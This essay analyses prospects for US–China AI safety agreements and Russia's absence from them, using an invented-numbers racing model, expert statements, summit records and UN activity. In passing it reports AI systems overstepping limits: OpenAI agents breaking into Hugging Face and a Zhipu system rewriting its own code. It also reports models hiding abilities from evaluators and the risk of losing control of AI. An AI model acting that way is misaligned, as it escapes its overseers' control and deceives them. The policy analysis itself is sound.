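Governments can sign an agreement without sharing a forecast, as long as each prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it. Many disagreements among experts therefore matter little for such agreements. For example, Song-Chun Zhu thinks general AI needs built-in values and Tang Jie is betting on self-training, but both views are compatible with a rule against models that help people make biological weapons.

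A disagreement about how likely disaster is can block a deal, and so can a mistake about what the other side believes.

### Racing or holding back: an example with invented numbers

Suppose states A and B each choose either to race to build the most powerful AI or to hold back. If no disaster happens, each state scores the result for itself as follows.

| Invented scores | The other state holds back | The other state races |
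|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 60 | 20 |
| This state races | 100 | 60 |

Winning alone is worth 100 and losing is worth 20. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average of 60. If both hold back, they share slower benefits, also worth 60. A disaster leaves both with 0. It can happen only if at least one state races, and each state makes its own estimate of the probability.

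If A is sure that B will hold back, A gets 60 by also holding back. Racing gives A 100 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so holding back is better for A if it puts the chance of disaster above 40%.

If government A is sure that government B will race, A should race too, even if it thinks disaster is 90% likely. Holding back would not reduce the danger, and A would also lose the race.

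A will usually be unsure whether B will hold back. If *q* is the probability that B does, A should hold back when it estimates the probability of disaster to be above 40 / (40 + 60*q*).

| Chance that the other state holds back | Estimate of disaster above which holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 0% | Never |

Now suppose both states put the chance of disaster at 60%, but each thinks the other puts it at 10%. A state with an estimate of 10% would race whatever the other did. Because of this mistake about the other's beliefs, each state expects the other to race, and races too. Each then has an expected score of 24. If both had held back, each would have expected 60. To avoid this race, state A must know state B's real estimate, and must also know that B knows A's.

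If B's estimate really is 10%, sharing it will not help, but a treaty with inspections might. Suppose inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond, reducing the prize for racing alone from 100 to 65. B would then expect 58.5 from cheating and 60 from keeping the agreement. A state that trusted its partner to comply would hold back at any estimate above about 8%. States that disagree about the danger can therefore still reach a deal if the expected gain from cheating is low enough.

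The thresholds also depend on how bad a disaster would be. A score of 0 makes extinction only 20 points worse than losing a race. If a state scored it at −700, the original 40% threshold would fall to 5%, which was the median estimate of an "extremely bad" outcome in the 2023 survey of AI authors. The example also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. A lone racer might feel less pressure and take more care, which would make holding back alone more attractive than it is in the example.

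### Different dates, different urgency

Suppose a treaty takes three years to negotiate. One government thinks there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI will arrive within two years, while another thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within twenty. If the chance is the same every year, the first government sees a 65% chance that the treaty will come too late, and the second sees a 10% chance. The first will want a rough freeze at once, while the second will prefer to wait for better inspection methods.

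Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive already affect policy on chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that the case for strict controls on chip exports to China depends on superintelligence being close. It also said that AI progress had levelled off, which the past year has shown to be wrong. But its reasoning about export controls is sound, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 has much less reason to give up the Chinese market today.

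*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that the two countries ban unsafe AI, with limits that apply only if models come too close to being able to cause global threats. The two governments could sign such a treaty without agreeing on when that will happen. A government that expects it in 2045 would think it was giving up nothing for almost twenty years, and one that expects it in 2028 would get protection in time.

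Governments would have to agree on how to test whether a model has reached the threshold, which is difficult. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that models may hide their abilities from evaluators. A country that is behind could also object that the threshold would take effect just as it was catching up.

### What experts have signed together

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. Their joint texts became more specific between 2023 and 2025.

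| Statement | What it asked for | Signatories from China include |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness, safety guarantees from developers, and independent research on verification | Andrew Yao |
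| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design | Andrew Yao |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the 2023 statement. It was a single sentence with no specific proposals, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. The Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2023 pause letter, organised the statement on superintelligence. The International Dialogues are Track 2 talks, meetings of non-officials from rival countries on a subject their governments find hard to discuss. Western participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua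 Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The Beijing red lines are the most useful of these texts for a treaty because they describe behaviour, so governments can apply them without defining AGI or predicting when it will arrive. Under them, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power unduly, or substantially help people to build weapons of mass destruction. It also should not carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

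But developers have since moved closer to some of the lines. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 approached or crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much harm they did. Zhipu's plan to let a system rewrite its own code without waiting for engineers could breach the line on self-improvement, though it might still comply if people approved each round.

The Chinese signatories are eminent, but the same few names keep appearing, and each person signs only for themselves. The statements show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text about losing control of AI, but they are weak evidence that China's government or companies would accept the limits.

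No prominent scientist or official working in Russia appears to have signed any of the five statements, though some Russians may have signed the one on superintelligence, which was open to the public. The dialogues bring together people from the countries with the strongest AI, so Russia's absence may have more to do with invitations than with beliefs. The war in Ukraine has also cut many scientific ties. Western and Chinese researchers who have worked together for several years don't know any Russian researchers as well as they know each other.

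### What governments had agreed by the end of 2024

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Russia did not take part. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and mentioned problems of control, but it created no limits or inspections. It matters mainly as a precedent, because it shows that the Chinese government had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm in an international text almost a year before the first version of its own Framework.

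American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. In November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their records of the meeting.

The Lima understanding was easy to accept because neither side wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It didn't require the two leaders to share a view of AGI, since a government that thinks AI is unreliable and one that thinks it will soon be superhuman can both want a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The understanding has no inspections, and inspectors would struggle to check the software in a nuclear command system anyway.

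### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Shared concerns are easier to find in policy documents than in speeches. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese government texts and company policies in their original languages. They used categories adapted from AGORA, a database of AI policies, to record the risks and proposed remedies in each document.

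Documents from both countries showed strong or moderate overlap on several points. These included concerns about systems that are unreliable or whose workings nobody can see. They also included the views that governments should involve companies, researchers and the public, and that AI itself can help make things safer.

These are mostly practical subjects that engineers could work on together. They could compare ways of testing whether a medical system gives dependable answers, for example, without discussing superintelligence. Such work would not restrain a race, but some of the skills would also help inspectors, who will need reliable tests for dangerous abilities.

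Overlap between governments' documents can suggest more agreement than there is. Two governments can both call for transparency when one wants companies to inform the public and the other wants them to inform the regulator. The Chinese term 安全 causes the same problem because it can mean either safety or security. The comparison, which did not cover Russia, came out in 2025, before China's Framework described deceptive and self-accelerating AI as a present problem, so a new one might find more agreement about loss of control.

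### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments' records of these meetings often differ.

In May, China and the United States announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compares the two governments' records in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity can help leaders agree on a general relationship, but it would be dangerous in a rule about AI, because each side could think it was complying while the other saw a violation.

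China also had practical reasons to talk. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, while Chinese networks remain exposed. That fear gives Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. But Beijing also hopes AI agents will let it leap ahead, so it wants to deploy them faster, and neither motive depends on when AGI arrives.

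#### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

The clearest results came in September, when the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange will happen "by" November according to the American text and "in" November according to the Chinese one.

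*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), an English report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence". The difference would matter if a later treaty limited "super intelligence" and one side thought that meant only machines far beyond human ability.

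An incident channel could be valuable whatever the two governments forecast about AI. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The US government might also hesitate to admit that an American company had lost control of an AI.

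Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the talks around the September summit as the countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva meeting was two years earlier. At the same time, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported.

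After the summit, Trump went further and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears that AI would kill everyone to "hoaxes", and said that a country in the lead should not open its technology to its rival. In the worked example, he would be a player who races because he thinks disaster is very unlikely and expects to win.

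#### November: human control, in two versions

In the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

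A promise to involve people in every military decision is different from a promise to involve them only in major operations. Only the second would allow a drone to choose its own target after it loses its radio link. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or just switching the system on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

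The Chinese record, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), contains no military pledge. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His wording is broader than Bessent's because it also covers civilian AI, but he says only that the countries "should" do this, and the record does not list it among the points they agreed on. In the same record, Trump names super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, after farm products and energy. That is hard to reconcile with his September remarks about not opening up to a rival.

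| Subject | American or Western accounts of Shenzhen | Chinese record of Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Bessent: both leaders agreed that people must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control of all AI | Xi called for it, according to Euronews | Xi called for it |
| "Guardrails" | "Minimum guardrails" agreed, according to BigGo Finance | Not mentioned |
| Regulation | Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews | Not mentioned |
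| Next step | Meeting in Miami in mid-December | An action plan for "strategic stability", with no details on AI |

The record supports a shared US and Chinese preference for human control, and perhaps an oral promise about major military operations, but not the claim that the two countries have agreed on limits for developing AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish guardrails, but BigGo is a news aggregator and its article lists no rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the same talks as a contrast between the two leaders.

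The Chinese record also doesn't mention the dialogue's next meeting, which was due that month. It includes a call for the two sides' teams to keep up with the leaders, which may hint that officials were moving slowly.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, according to *Development under control*, an article in the Belarusian state publication SB News. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. The United States does not appear to be one of them.

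Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) describes the organization's purpose as cooperation on technology and preventing a digital divide, which a race to develop AI could widen. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports that the Russian government formally accepted the agreement in November. This acceptance makes Russia a committed member of the organization.

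Russia's reasons probably have little to do with loss of control. *Разумный союз* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia on what the country would gain, described the organisation in its page title as an AI alliance to counterbalance the West. Putin's main worry about AI is dependence on foreign technology, and an organisation that promises wider access to AI partly addresses that.

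The agreement mentions safe AI, but none of the published descriptions includes limits on training, tests for dangerous abilities or inspections. Members of the organisation could share a safety standard, and China could use the organisation to spread its Framework. But the organisation can't restrain a race between the leading powers while one of them is not a member.

### The United Nations

The UN includes nearly every country but can require little of the most powerful ones. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and one by China. In August 2025 it created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly global dialogue on governing AI. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with Russia and China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

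A shared scientific panel could make the kind of mistake that starts a race in the worked example less likely, because governments would at least argue from the same evidence. American opposition limits how much the panel can help, because it will need data from the strongest AI companies, which are American.

Russia supports UN work on AI but not limits on military AI. It has voted against resolutions on autonomous weapons, and it could use its Security Council veto to block enforcement of an AI treaty against a country that broke it.

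### Are the warnings just diplomacy?

Sceptics think much of this activity is for show. China's calls for human control make it look responsible to countries that distrust American companies, and they don't constrain China as long as nobody enforces them. The same criticism could be made of the United States, since Bessent called the military pledge one of the main achievements of Trump's trip before either side had explained it. The Qiushi article on threats to human survival also recommended starting with subjects such as disaster relief.

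A statement made for diplomatic reasons can still be useful. Once Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, Chinese regulators can cite him when they want stricter rules, and foreign negotiators can ask what he is doing about it. A government's willingness to give something up is better evidence of its commitment, and neither China nor Russia has yet accepted a limit on its most advanced AI as part of an agreement.

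Verification is a more serious problem. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which satellites and inspectors can find. Software improvements are much harder to detect. The Zhipu agent that sped up a model did so on the same chips, so nothing would have looked different from outside the building. If AI increasingly improves itself this way, inspectors will learn less each year from counting chips. Even with an agreement, governments also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

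But inspections can deter cheating without catching all of it. In the worked example, they only had to cut the reward for cheating from 100 to 65. A country that could cheat only with small, scattered groups of chips might decide that the gain was not worth the risk of exposure. This holds only while large amounts of computing power give a large advantage, so governments have a reason to negotiate early if AI self-improvement is coming soon.

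Mistrust affects even the people who announce agreements. In the interview where he described the military pledge, Bessent also said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres. Chinese officials can easily conclude that talk of safety and attempts to hold China back are part of one policy. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts saw a risk common to both countries but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

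AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* replies that the United States and the Soviet Union also competed in nuclear technology, yet signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines. It recommends that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not want to undermine the Chinese government's authority. That would address the first fear in the state security minister's September essay without requiring agreement about superintelligence. The comparison is limited because missiles are easier to count than software, and because the first hotline came only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides.

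Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers another reply. It argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, each country could adopt many of them without waiting for the other. This is persuasive for testing and reporting rules, which take a small part of a company's budget. It does not apply to a long pause, which would set the leader back much more and for which each government most needs the other's promise to do the same.

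A reader commenting on *Contain and verify*, an essay on how competition between the United States and China might end, argues that a treaty between two countries would eventually have to bind everyone on Earth to prevent superintelligence.

### What an agreement would lose without Russia

An American-Chinese limit on training the most powerful models could work without Russia at first, because Russia is behind. Its 2030 target for the total computing power of all its supercomputers equals only about 1,000 to 15,000 leading Nvidia chips. Leaving out a country at war would also simplify negotiations.

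The protection would weaken as training required fewer chips. If the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years, which is within the range of the Russian target. Russia could also download or steal a model instead of training one. A two-country agreement might therefore provide protection for a few years, and the two governments would need a plan for other countries before it ended.

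Russia's absence would matter more for nuclear weapons, where it is not behind. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear use, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to do the same. China later joined the United States in affirming the principle in Lima, but Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, does not appear to have made the promise. Until it does, American and Chinese planners must allow for the possibility of a Russian system that reacts faster than people can, and they may feel pressure to automate more of their own systems.

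An incident channel between the United States and China would also not cover attacks from Russia. If an AI agent entered an American bank through Chinese servers, the two governments could use the channel to ask each other about it. They would have no agreed way to ask the Russian government, even if the agent had been launched from Russia.

Past treaties have worked, though imperfectly, without important powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. France and China did not join, and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The ban still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because the countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped. An AI agreement with similar gaps might work less well, since a single uncontrolled system could be enough to cause a disaster.

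China is better placed than the United States to bring Russia into an agreement. China and Russia already belong to the same AI organisation, and Chinese open-weight models could give Russian companies a reason to accept Chinese safety conditions. Putin has predicted an international agreement on AI, but he has not said what Russia would give up for one.
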